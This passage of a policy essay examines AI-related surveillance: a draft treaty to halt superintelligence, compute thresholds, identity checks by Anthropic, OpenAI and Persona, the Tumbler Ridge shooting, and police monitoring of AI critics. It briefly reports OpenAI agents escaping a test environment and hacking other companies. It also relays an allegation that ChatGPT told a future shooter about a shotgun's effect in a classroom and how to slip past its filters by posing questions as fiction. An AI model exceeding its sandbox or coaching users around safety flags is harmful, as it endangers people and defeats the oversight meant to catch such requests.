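The checks on states have a large gap because inspecting a suspected site requires the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. These two countries have the most advanced AI, and either could veto an inspection of itself. Nuclear inspections also depend on consent, but the country being inspected isn't usually one of only two members of the body that authorises them. To compensate, the draft relies on each power's spies and on whistleblowers, who could claim asylum abroad. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

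### Limits on researchers

A limit on compute stops working if researchers learn to build equally capable AI with less of it. The draft would therefore ban research that made general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites. Nobody could fund, teach or publish research that the coalition had prohibited. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

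To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics or now worked in related fields. They could also track those people's jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The interviews and job tracking would be surveillance of individuals, who would be selected for what they know, whether or not anyone suspected them of anything.

The number of people monitored would depend on the level of AI expertise that officials set as the threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues expect that only the smaller groups would need monitoring, since few people can advance the most capable systems. But they concede that a handful of researchers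 with ordinary hardware might pursue a different approach to AI, and that such a project would be hard to detect. If governments took that possibility seriously, they would have a reason to monitor many more people than the 5,000 researchers at leading companies.

The draft has a precedent in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government. Courts have not settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI would be harder to keep secret, because private companies and universities already share so much of the relevant knowledge. A technique that improves a medical model may also improve a general one, so officials would have a lot of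 discretion to decide what counted as dangerous.

The treaty's plan for sharing information is also worrying. Its technical body would have to protect confidential material, but it would also pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. With bank reports and phone records, the number of agencies with access seemed to matter more than how revealing the data was. Under the treaty, two rival intelligence services would receive details of each other's most valuable AI researchers, which they would want regardless of any concern about superintelligence.

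Vendors have little to do with this proposal. Chip makers could face limits on annual production, and AI companies would lose their next products. The main beneficiaries would be the two governments with vetoes, along with anyone the treaty saved. The critics' fear that monitoring will outlast its purpose is more relevant. The treaty would have no expiry date. Members would review it every three years, but only the Executive Council could amend it. A country that left would have to give up its large clusters or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as years of success in solving safety problems, but leave the details open.

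### The milder proposals of 2026

Three proposals from within the AI industry would require much less monitoring. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, over 1,200 employees of AI companies published the first proposal, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) records. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing AI if that ever becomes necessary.

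The research the letter requests wouldn't put anyone under watch, but using the resulting tools would. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction may build AI above a specified level of capability. To do that, a government needs to know who is training what. To coordinate pacing across borders, it also needs evidence that rivals aren't training in secret, which again involves finding and monitoring chips. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, argues that governments must lay the groundwork early, or they will end up unable to coordinate or forced to use much worse methods. Bostrom made a similar case for building surveillance capacity before an emergency, though pacing tools would target AI developers rather than the whole population.

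In the second, more specific proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but wants legislation to slow the most advanced development. Companies would have to assess risks before training the most advanced models or using them internally, and give independent evaluators "employee-like access". A government agency or licensed testers would examine the models, and officials could block unsafe ones. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that a company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait.

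Most of this is oversight of a few companies, though enforcing the wait would still require someone to read a company's internal logs to check what its employees and AI agents were using the new model for. Amodei's policy towards China would have wider effects. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off remote access from China to data centres. Data centre operators can't refuse Chinese customers unless they know who all their customers are, including those that use shell companies. A plan to monitor a few AI developers can therefore lead to identity checks on everyone who rents computing power.

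OpenAI published the third proposal on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first test would be whether people could still monitor what the model was doing.

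Altman and Brockman would set the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e<sup>−(average log-probability that the model gave to each correct next piece of text)</sup>

A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of eight, and a lower score is better. Scores depend on the test text and on how each model divides it into pieces, so companies can't directly compare their own figures. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that comparison is difficult and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

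An independent tester could fix much of this by running every leading model on the same unpublished text, without seeing any user's data. That would make this proposal the least intrusive of the three for ordinary people. But a tester can only score models it knows about. Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce the limits, and catching a secret project would require some of the chip monitoring in MIRI's draft.

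The companies' warnings have had limited political success. After Amodei and other industry leaders urged a slower pace in September 2026, President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In securitisation theory's terms, they made a securitising move and the most powerful member of their audience rejected it. The White House has since reached a voluntary accord with AI companies, and members of Congress have proposed measures as strong as a permanent ban on superintelligence. But no government has adopted anything like worldwide monitoring of computing. Critics predicted that fear of catastrophe would lead governments to demand monitoring, and that hasn't happened in the case where catastrophe is most clearly the reason given for it.

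### How the training limit could fall

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold every year. To keep catching the same capability, a limit that starts at 10<sup>24</sup> operations would have to fall as well:

limit after *t* years = 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 3<sup>*t*</sup>

After one year it would be about 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, and after three years 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup>.

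The threefold rate is an assumption that Scher and colleagues take from a 2024 study of past progress by Ho and colleagues. It remains the usual estimate for training compute. In November 2025 OpenAI estimated that the cost of a given level of intelligence was falling about 40-fold a year, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risk, Outlines Safety Push*. That figure can't replace the threefold rate in the formula, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper and companies run models more efficiently. Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

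This would greatly affect ordinary computer owners. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s running continuously would take two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is why the draft exempts smaller clusters. The same 16 chips would perform 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations in 27 days. To make the forbidden training take two years again, governments would have to lower the limit for unmonitored clusters from 16 chips to about 0.6 of a chip. A rule that had applied to equipment worth half a million dollars would then apply to anyone who owned one H100, worth about $31,000 in 2025. After five years the limit would be 0.07 of a chip, which is within the range of a good gaming card.

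Inflation tightened the threshold for bank reports automatically, but a fixed compute limit would catch less each year as developers learned to do more with less compute, so officials would have to lower it. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could do so immediately for 30 days if delay posed a security risk, after which the United States and China would have to agree. A US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a stronger safeguard. It would require government testing of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and that definition could change only with Congress's approval, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Requiring approval would make changes slower, and if Congress took two years to act, a developer might by then reach the same capability with a ninth of the compute.

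MIRI proposes to address this with the ban on research. The threefold rate comes from a period when anyone could publish better methods, so if the ban worked, the limit might barely need to change. The better governments monitor and control researchers, the fewer computers they would need to monitor. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all if the ban failed, and say it would be morally undesirable to try.

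Inference could also widen the monitoring. In 2025 MIRI's researchers thought that existing models couldn't do much to help build superintelligence, so inspectors would mainly need to distinguish training from inference. In proposing a waiting period, Amodei assumes that new models can now substantially improve their successors. If so, inspectors would also need to know what a running model was working on, which power meters can't show. They might have to read its work, including private material from companies and individuals. The draft mostly avoids this, and Scher and colleagues admit that controls on inference would be more invasive.

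### The police-state objection

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made an early form of the objection to a lasting halt in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Belrose argued that as chips get cheaper and methods improve, more people become able to carry out dangerous training. A government that wants to keep preventing it must control more and more ordinary machines, and since one country's failure would endanger everyone, all governments must do the same, which in the end only a police state could manage. Belrose also expected a pause to harm safety research, because false theories would survive when researchers had no new evidence to test them against.

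Defenders of a halt reply that large clusters are few and easy to see. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips needs a huge building and an enormous power supply, and many owners announce theirs. The supply chain is also narrow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them.

Both sides can be right, depending on the threshold. The table uses MIRI's assumption that an H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second. It also uses Scher and colleagues' judgement of how easily governments could find clusters of each size. The times are rough because large clusters waste more of their capacity.

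| H100 chips | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> | Time to 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12 days | 3 hours | 6 minutes | Easy |
| 10,000 | 4 months | 28 hours | 1 hour | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 3 years | 12 days | 10 hours | Unclear |
| 100 | 32 years | 4 months | 4 days | Difficult below this size |
| 16 | 200 years | 2 years | 27 days | Challenging |

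Defenders of monitoring are right that governments could enforce a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations while leaving homes, universities and almost all businesses alone. Anyone who wanted to break the limit within a few months would need about 10,000 chips, and intelligence agencies could probably find them.

MIRI's own limit of 10<sup>24</sup> is harder to defend in this way. A hundred chips, worth about $3 million, could exceed it in four months and would fit in an ordinary commercial building. To find them, governments would need sales records, informants and powers to search business premises. This would be intrusive, but tax inspectors and customs officers have comparable powers in countries that are not police states. The monitoring would mostly affect organisations that could afford millions of dollars' worth of specialised equipment.

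At 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup>, the objection is mostly right. Sixteen chips could finish the work within a month, and one chip could do it in about 14 months. Governments would have to track individual chips and their owners, and a few more years of progress would make the work possible on gaming computers. Enforcement would then need something much closer to Bostrom's panopticon, at least for people's computers.

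If the limit fell threefold each year, it would drop from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over four years and to 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> three years after that. The visibility of large clusters therefore supports a halt of a few years much better than one of several decades.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse their system, but argue that the current path is more likely to end in tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they say, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a serious reply for anyone who thinks superintelligence is coming soon. It is much less reassuring to someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely, because the system would definitely increase state power in order to prevent a tyranny they consider improbable. Scher and colleagues also point out that the US government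 already conducts extensive surveillance, but this shows only that more monitoring is feasible, not that governments would use it with restraint.

The strongest case for a halt lasting decades is that the research ban could stop the computing limit from falling, so that governments would never have to monitor small computers. But this depends on the treaty's provisions for monitoring individuals, restricting what they may teach and publish, and giving details of their work to two governments.

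## Identity checks and conversation monitoring of AI users

AI companies already monitor their own users, although no government monitors computing worldwide. They ask some customers to prove who they are, which banks call know-your-customer (KYC), and they scan what people type for signs of crime or violence. Much of this is voluntary, so the companies largely decide whom to check, what to keep and when to call the police.

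### Passports and selfies at Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users of its chatbot, Claude, for identity documents. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a request can appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Anthropic doesn't list the capabilities there or explain what triggers an integrity check.

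The user photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. Persona, the identity-checking company, collects and holds the images on Anthropic's instructions. Anthropic can view them through Persona's platform, for example to settle an appeal, but doesn't copy them to its own systems. Anthropic promises not to train AI models on the images and to share them with outsiders only in response to valid legal demands. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, shows that the privacy policy in force from July 2026 also covers "facial geometry templates", measurements of a face that software can compare with other images.

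Anthropic says its identity checks are meant to prevent abuse, enforce its rules and meet legal obligations. According to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, the company also presented them as part of its commitments on AI safety. The Miami Herald reported that after users objected to the new privacy policy in June, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said it affected only a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. The State of AI's *Anthropic Wants Some Claude Users to Prove Who They Are* (2026) reports that the company also denied any connection with the release of its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos.

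These explanations aren't quite consistent. An appeal route for flagged accounts is much narrower than a check that can appear whenever someone tries to use a particular capability. Anthropic also says that it uses the data only to confirm who people are, but its contract lets Persona use the data to improve its fraud prevention. This second purpose is disclosed, and it presumably helps Persona's other customers too.

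After an identity check, Anthropic may ban an account because the user is under 18, signed up from an unsupported location or repeatedly broke the rules. A passport is good evidence of a user's age but no evidence of whether they are planning an attack.

According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the July policy covers only individual accounts, and businesses and developers have separate agreements. Anthropic has since added a check aimed more directly at dangerous abilities. ConductAtlas records that Anthropic's November 2026 usage policy includes a Cyber Verification Program for "dual-use" research, which could help either defenders or attackers.

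### OpenAI's checks on developers and businesses

In April 2025, OpenAI announced identity checks for organisations that wanted to build products on some of its advanced models. It said a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules, and that the checks would reduce unsafe use while keeping the models widely available. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* notes that the company had recently said it would remove accounts in China and North Korea that it suspected of using its technology for surveillance and influence operations.

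OpenAI's current rules, in *API Organization Verification*, cover certain products, features, models and programmes. A business may have to supply its legal name, address, tax number and intended use, which OpenAI can compare with official records. An individual needs a government identity document and sometimes a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. Anyone who fails keeps their existing access, but staff can't override the result or give further details, so an honest developer may never find out why they failed. In these rules, OpenAI doesn't name the firm that does the checks or say how long it keeps the documents.

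OpenAI's identity checks have already spread beyond their first purpose, which was to stop developers from misusing its models. Businesses that want to advertise with OpenAI now have to verify themselves too. Advertisers have no connection with dangerous AI, though few people would object to checking them.

OpenAI also runs a check that requires no documents. Since 2023, Persona has compared OpenAI users' details with lists of people under sanctions. Persona advertises that OpenAI screens "millions of users each month" this way, 99% of them automatically. The details became public largely because Persona made a mistake.

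### The exposed Persona files

On 16 February 2026 a security researcher known as Celeste and two colleagues reported finding 2,456 of Persona's files on a publicly accessible server whose address included "withpersona-gov.com". The files were source maps, which turn the compressed code that runs in a web browser back into something a programmer can read. The code described 269 kinds of check. It could compare selfies with pictures of politicians, search for bad press in 14 categories including terrorism and espionage, and file suspicious activity reports with FinCEN.

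Persona shut down the server within half an hour of hearing about it. In *Post-incident review*, Harris (2026), the company's director of security, wrote that the domain had never had any federal customers and contained no customer data. An engineer testing a new system had left the source maps switched on. The code was the same code that every visitor's browser downloads, only easier to read. Harris accepted that Persona's policy on such files had been unclear.

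Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, also answered some of the researchers' questions by email. Celeste (2026) published the exchange in *the watchers, pt. 2* and marked which of his answers outsiders could check. The table compares what the code could do with what the researchers or Persona established about AI users.

| What the code could do | What is known about its use on AI users |
|---|---|
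| Run 269 kinds of check | Persona says no customer uses all of them |
| Compare faces with those of politicians or people under sanctions | Persona says OpenAI doesn't use either feature |
| Search for bad press about a person | Neither side showed this happening to AI users |
| File reports with FinCEN and its Canadian counterpart | Persona says financial institutions file their own reports, and that it sends neither agency any OpenAI data |
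| Compare names with sanctions lists | Confirmed. Public records show a dedicated OpenAI server running since November 2023, and Persona says it checks names, birth dates and countries |

The files revealed what Persona could sell. Sanctions screening was the only practice that both sides confirmed, and it had started about 18 months before OpenAI announced its identity checks. Some readers drew conclusions that went far beyond the evidence. The exposed server, "onyx", shared its name with a surveillance tool used by US immigration police, but the code didn't mention the agency, and Song said an engineer had named the server after a Pokémon. Persona's junior employees received threats, and Celeste removed their names from the original post.

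Much of Persona's defence still relies on Song's word, which he backed with a signed statement. Outsiders can't confirm his claim that the OpenAI server stores nothing. He also didn't explain when police could see the data of people who fail a check.

Song volunteered that more than 99% of the matches Persona finds on its lists of sanctioned people and politicians are false, and that 20 names cause over 40% of the errors. As with Bostrom's panopticon, most alarms are false because the targets are rare. Persona offers its customers a face comparison, done with the person's consent, to clear people who were wrongly matched. This may well spare innocent people delays when they open bank accounts, but it also means that a check based on very little information becomes a reason to collect a scan of someone's face.

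Persona's statement about federal customers described its position in February, when it was already seeking contracts with US agencies. Song said the contracts would only help agencies secure their own employees' accounts. In May, Persona (2026) announced that it had been authorised to sell to federal agencies. A reseller's sales director said in the announcement that Persona could help agencies "modernize identity verification for digital services", which sounds broader than securing employees' accounts.

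Theft of identity documents is a more ordinary danger, and it has already happened elsewhere. Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, reports that in 2025 hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 users of Discord, a messaging platform, through a contractor other than Persona. Discord had tried Persona for less than a month and ended the trial before the source maps came to light.

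Peter Thiel's firm Founders Fund has invested in both Persona and Anthropic, as Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* points out. The fund could therefore profit when Anthropic pays Persona. Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, said that Thiel wasn't on the board, didn't advise the company and had no part in its decisions. Anthropic says it chose Persona for its technology, privacy controls and security. Persona also works for Coursera and Okta, so a company doesn't need a shared investor to become its customer. The link is worth disclosing, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic adopted identity checks to make money for anyone.

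### When companies read conversations and call the police

Besides checking who users are, AI companies can scan conversations for signs of what they might do. OpenAI described its procedure in August 2025. Software flags conversations in which someone seems to be planning to hurt others, and a small team of trained reviewers reads them and can ban the account. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, the company may refer the case to the police. OpenAI said it wasn't referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

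Anthropic's terms give it more discretion. Under the January 2026 policy that ConductAtlas reproduces, the company could disclose personal data to authorities to assist investigations, and to others if it decided this was necessary to protect someone's health or safety. The July version lets it share data with police, other authorities or third parties when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary for purposes such as preventing serious harm to people or property, dealing with fraud or other illegal activity, and enforcing its own terms.

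Neither version requires a court order or an imminent threat. The earlier clause was already broad, though some users treated the July wording as a betrayal. Both versions describe what Anthropic may do, so they reveal little about how often it contacts the police or what its reviewers count as serious. Anthropic is more definite about child sexual abuse material, committing to report any it detects, according to ConductAtlas' *Mandatory CSAM Reporting to Authorities*.

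Anthropic publishes reports on the data requests it receives from governments, including emergency requests. These give outsiders some idea of how often authorities ask the company for data. The counts may not include cases in which the company contacts the authorities first, which depend most on its own judgement.

Scanning can also override a user's choice not to have their conversations used to train Anthropic's models. Under both versions of the policy, the company may still use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its detection of harmful content or for safety research, even if the user has opted out of training. This could happen to a novelist who did nothing wrong but whose violent scene triggered the filter.

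### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and wounded 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, before taking her own life. Five of the dead were students at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities", according to Global News' *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the attack.

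According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, an automated review flagged messages that referred to gun violence, and OpenAI employees discussed alerting the Canadian police but decided against it. OpenAI explained that the messages fell short of its standard for a referral, which Geist (2026) quotes in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Canadian privacy law allowed OpenAI to tell the police in such a case but didn't require it to.

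Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* relays further details that the magazine Mother Jones published in September. The banned account had reportedly discussed attacking a famous shopping mall. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, on which ChatGPT allegedly described how effective a shotgun would be in a crowded classroom. It also allegedly advised her to avoid further flags by presenting her questions as fiction and leaving out real places. OpenAI didn't respond to requests for comment on the article.

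If the report is right, OpenAI's decision looks worse than it did in February, because a real target makes a threat more credible, though not imminent. The attack came eight months later in a different place. Nobody can know whether calling the police would have prevented the attack, but it would have given them a chance to investigate her.

The case is poor evidence that companies need to scan more. OpenAI's software detected the danger early, and employees understood it well enough to debate calling the police. The company then failed to report the danger or stop a banned user from returning. Identity checks could have helped with the second failure, since requiring a different identity document for each account makes it harder to come back. But Van Rootselaar was using an ordinary chatbot, so OpenAI would have had to check all its users to be sure of catching her.

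A police spokesman said that every company that received a request eventually complied. The provincial government had less success. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained about this in September while announcing that the province had sued OpenAI in California.

### What Canada asked for

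Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting. He said afterwards that he hadn't heard any of the "concrete solutions" he had expected. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that if the company didn't make changes very quickly, the government would, according to Castanet's *Should the federal government bring in stricter rules about artificial intelligence?*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wanted national rules on when AI companies should contact the police.

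Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argued against a duty to report. He said that if the threshold were too low, people could face police investigations over things they had written privately. He also thought the principle would be hard to confine to chatbots, because emails, text messages and stored documents pass through technology companies too. He told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and that he saw no significant difference between that and monitoring chatbot conversations. Geist wanted companies to publish their thresholds and procedures, so that a minister wouldn't need a private meeting to learn them.

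The comparison with email is limited because a chatbot answers its users, whereas an email provider carries messages between people. ChatGPT allegedly helped Van Rootselaar with her questions. A company has a stronger duty to monitor its own product than its customers' messages to one another, but that duty mainly supports making the chatbot refuse to help, which doesn't require anyone to call the police.

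Vincent Paquin, a psychiatry researcher at McGill University, took the opposing view, telling Global News that the shooting was another sign of the risk of letting AI developers decide for themselves which safety framework is appropriate. Publishing a threshold wouldn't fully answer this objection, because a company could openly adopt a bad threshold.

The federal government's answer was closer to Geist's position. In June it introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would require chatbot companies to be open about when they report a user who intends to harm themselves or someone else, according to Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026). Under a clause quoted in Western Standard's *Liberals table bill banning social media accounts for children under 16*, the act does not require an operator "to proactively search content" for harmful material.

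That clause protects privacy less than it appears to, because the bill would also require chatbot companies to ensure that they intervene in a crisis. The bill would not order companies to scan conversations, but it is hard to see how they could meet this requirement without software that reads every one.

Mondaq's *Bill C-34* predicted that the bill would take a long time to take effect even if Parliament passed it, because the government would first have to set up a new commission and consult on each regulation. British Columbia thought the bill fell short, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September, Attorney General Sharma asked for a change to the Criminal Code that would make people and companies more clearly accountable for what AI does.

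By September, OpenAI had reviewed past cases, strengthened its assessment of threats and established direct contact with the national police's cybercrime centre, according to Solomon's office. Political pressure thus changed how the company deals with the police several months before any legal duty could. Acting sooner may save lives, but Parliament didn't debate the new arrangements, and the company could give in to pressure from ministers again for a less sympathetic cause.

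### Children, criminals and catastrophe

Very little of this monitoring began with fear that AI might kill everyone. Song said that businesses often screen for sanctions because of legal and reputational risks. The ministers who criticized OpenAI were responding to a school shooting. The most far-reaching proposals for identity checks in the United States are about children.

The GUARD Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and keep minors away from AI companions. The White House's framework for AI legislation, published in March 2026, also justifies age checks on child safety grounds. Companies can't identify children without checking adults too, so such a law could affect far more people than any measure Anthropic or OpenAI has introduced to prevent misuse.

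| Measure | Main reason given | Who faces the check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sanctions screening | Legal and reputational risk | Millions of users a month |
| OpenAI's organisation checks | Misuse by developers | Those who want certain products or models |
| Anthropic's identity checks | Abuse, company rules and the law | A "small subset" of users, according to Anthropic |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Research useful to attackers and defenders | People doing that research |
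| GUARD Act | Child safety | Potentially every user of the chatbots it covers |

Only Anthropic's and OpenAI's misuse checks have much to do with an AI risk narrative, and even they combine it with routine rule enforcement. The critics have a stronger case about vendors. The biometrics trade press has named firms likely to gain from age checks, and Biometric Update describes chatbots as the next online risk that people regularly single out for regulation. Those firms can expect many more customers from concern about child safety than from concern about bioterrorism.

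Because age and identity checks share technology, the reasons for them are easier to blur. Anthropic's verification terms cover both, and Persona sells both. A company that installed the system to keep out teenagers or stop hackers could easily use it for another purpose, such as sanctions screening. Legislators who debate one purpose at a time may never consider the combined system.

### Cato's eight premises

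The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues against broad know-your-customer (KYC) requirements for AI. It breaks the case for them into eight premises and contends that these premises mostly fail for AI. Its main example is a rule that would require an AI company to track customers who do cybersecurity work, ask what the work involves and keep their logs for at least 30 days.

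| Premise | Cato's objection |
|---|---|
| 1. People are generally free to do business without official records | None, since this is the starting point |
| 2. Some transactions carry a higher risk of crime | Regulators would struggle to separate risky cyber work from routine testing and repairs |
| 3. Other remedies are unavailable or inadequate | Nobody has properly tested heavier penalties, better enforcement or stronger defences |
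| 4. Knowing more about customers reduces the risk | Banks file huge numbers of reports that lead to few investigations |
| 5. Companies can detect the risky transactions precisely | Attackers and defenders may type the same request, and criminals will lie |
| 6. Companies won't collect too much or misuse it | The logs would show a thief which firms have which weaknesses |
| 7. Detection leads to enforcement | Many attackers are abroad, and agencies lack money and staff |
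| 8. Enforcement serves the public | Agencies may pursue start-ups, which would protect the largest AI companies |

The objection to keeping logs is persuasive. If thousands of companies had to describe their security work to one AI developer, a single break-in there could expose all their unrepaired flaws. Researchers and journalists who knew their questions were being recorded for possible government review might stop asking them, or switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run unmonitored on their own machines.

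The evidence from banking is less decisive. Cato counts only 275 investigations by the tax service in a year, but many other agencies also search the reports. The banks' record still supports Cato's broader warning about excessive paperwork.

In Cato's example, a security tester working for a rural hospital system and a member of a ransomware gang send a model identical requests to map a network's exposed services. Cato says that nobody could tell them apart without more information about the users, but that is a reason to ask who they are. Cato replies that honest firms will tell the truth and criminals will pretend to, so KYC would "filter for candor". This is a good objection to a questionnaire, but a weaker one to checking a company's claims against official registers or telephoning the hospital.

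### A narrower kind of check

Cato accepts KYC only when a developer gives a small group of partners early access to its most capable systems. The best reply to its critique starts from that concession: a few abilities in biology and cybersecurity could do so much harm that a developer should know who is using them, even if it leaves everyone else alone.

Suppose a model can find serious flaws in the software that runs a hospital. The developer could offer this ability to everybody, including criminals, or withhold it from everybody, which would also stop the hospital's own defenders from using it. A third option is to offer it only to people whose identity and work the developer has checked. Identity checks give people more freedom than a general refusal does. The same reasoning applies to a model that helps scientists design vaccines but could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

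This reply also addresses several of Cato's premises. A short list of abilities makes risky uses easier to identify, though people would still disagree about where an ability begins. Trying heavier penalties first makes sense for fraud, where society can learn from failures, but much less sense for an engineered pandemic, which might be over before anyone could evaluate the policy and whose creator might not care about prison. American courts may be unable to reach foreign attackers, but a developer can refuse them access without going to court.

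Open-weight models limit what identity checks can achieve, because an attacker who can download a comparable model doesn't need to pass one. Checks on the leading models therefore give defenders more time only while open models lag behind. Checks also can't detect bad intentions in someone with genuine documents and a respectable job, so the developer would still have to monitor approved users. This would mean keeping some of the logs that worry Cato, although for a much smaller group.

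The third weakness is that the list is hard to keep short. OpenAI's system has already expanded from developers to include advertisers, and Anthropic can use its system to remove people for being under 18 as well as for breaking its safety rules. A law could guard against this by naming the abilities that justify a check, forbidding any other use of the documents and setting a date for deleting them. Legislators would also need to resist extending it after the next tragedy. A check this narrow would have done nothing about Tumbler Ridge, where the alleged help consisted of remarks about a shotgun from a chatbot open to almost anyone.

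## Police and company monitoring of AI's critics

American police forces and at least one AI company also monitor people who oppose AI, citing the danger that anger about AI will turn violent. The people they monitor include residents who don't want a data centre near their homes and campaigners who think AI could drive humanity extinct.

### The fusion-centre documents

In late May 2026 WIRED published a report by Daniel Boguslaw on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centres, which are offices where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. Fusion centres spread across the United States after the September 2001 attacks, and there are now about 80.

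Officials in several of these agencies had begun to write about "anti-technology extremists". The New York Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau made the broadest forecast, according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into*. Its analysts wrote that AI might create a "chaotic atmosphere" over the next five years, which might fuel large protests that "devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity", especially in cities like New York. DHS and the FBI had not used the term "anti-tech violent extremism" in any public report on domestic extremism.

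The new label covers very different people. The New York bureau discussed Ziz LaSota, the alleged leader of a group with extreme views about AI and alleged links to several murders. Fusion centres tracked town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centres. heise online's *Internal documents* adds that the papers also mentioned demonstrations against Tesla.

The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026) describes one such document. The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre inside the Philadelphia police department, sent it to other agencies in December 2025. Analysts there wrote that violent extremists were "likely interested" in attacking AI data centres in the area. Much of their evidence came from the internet. One person wanted to "burn down" data centres. An anti-capitalist blog called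 for a "Butlerian Jihad", the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. Facebook users who commented on a meme about sabotage had discussed a proposed Amazon site, which the analysts considered a potential target.

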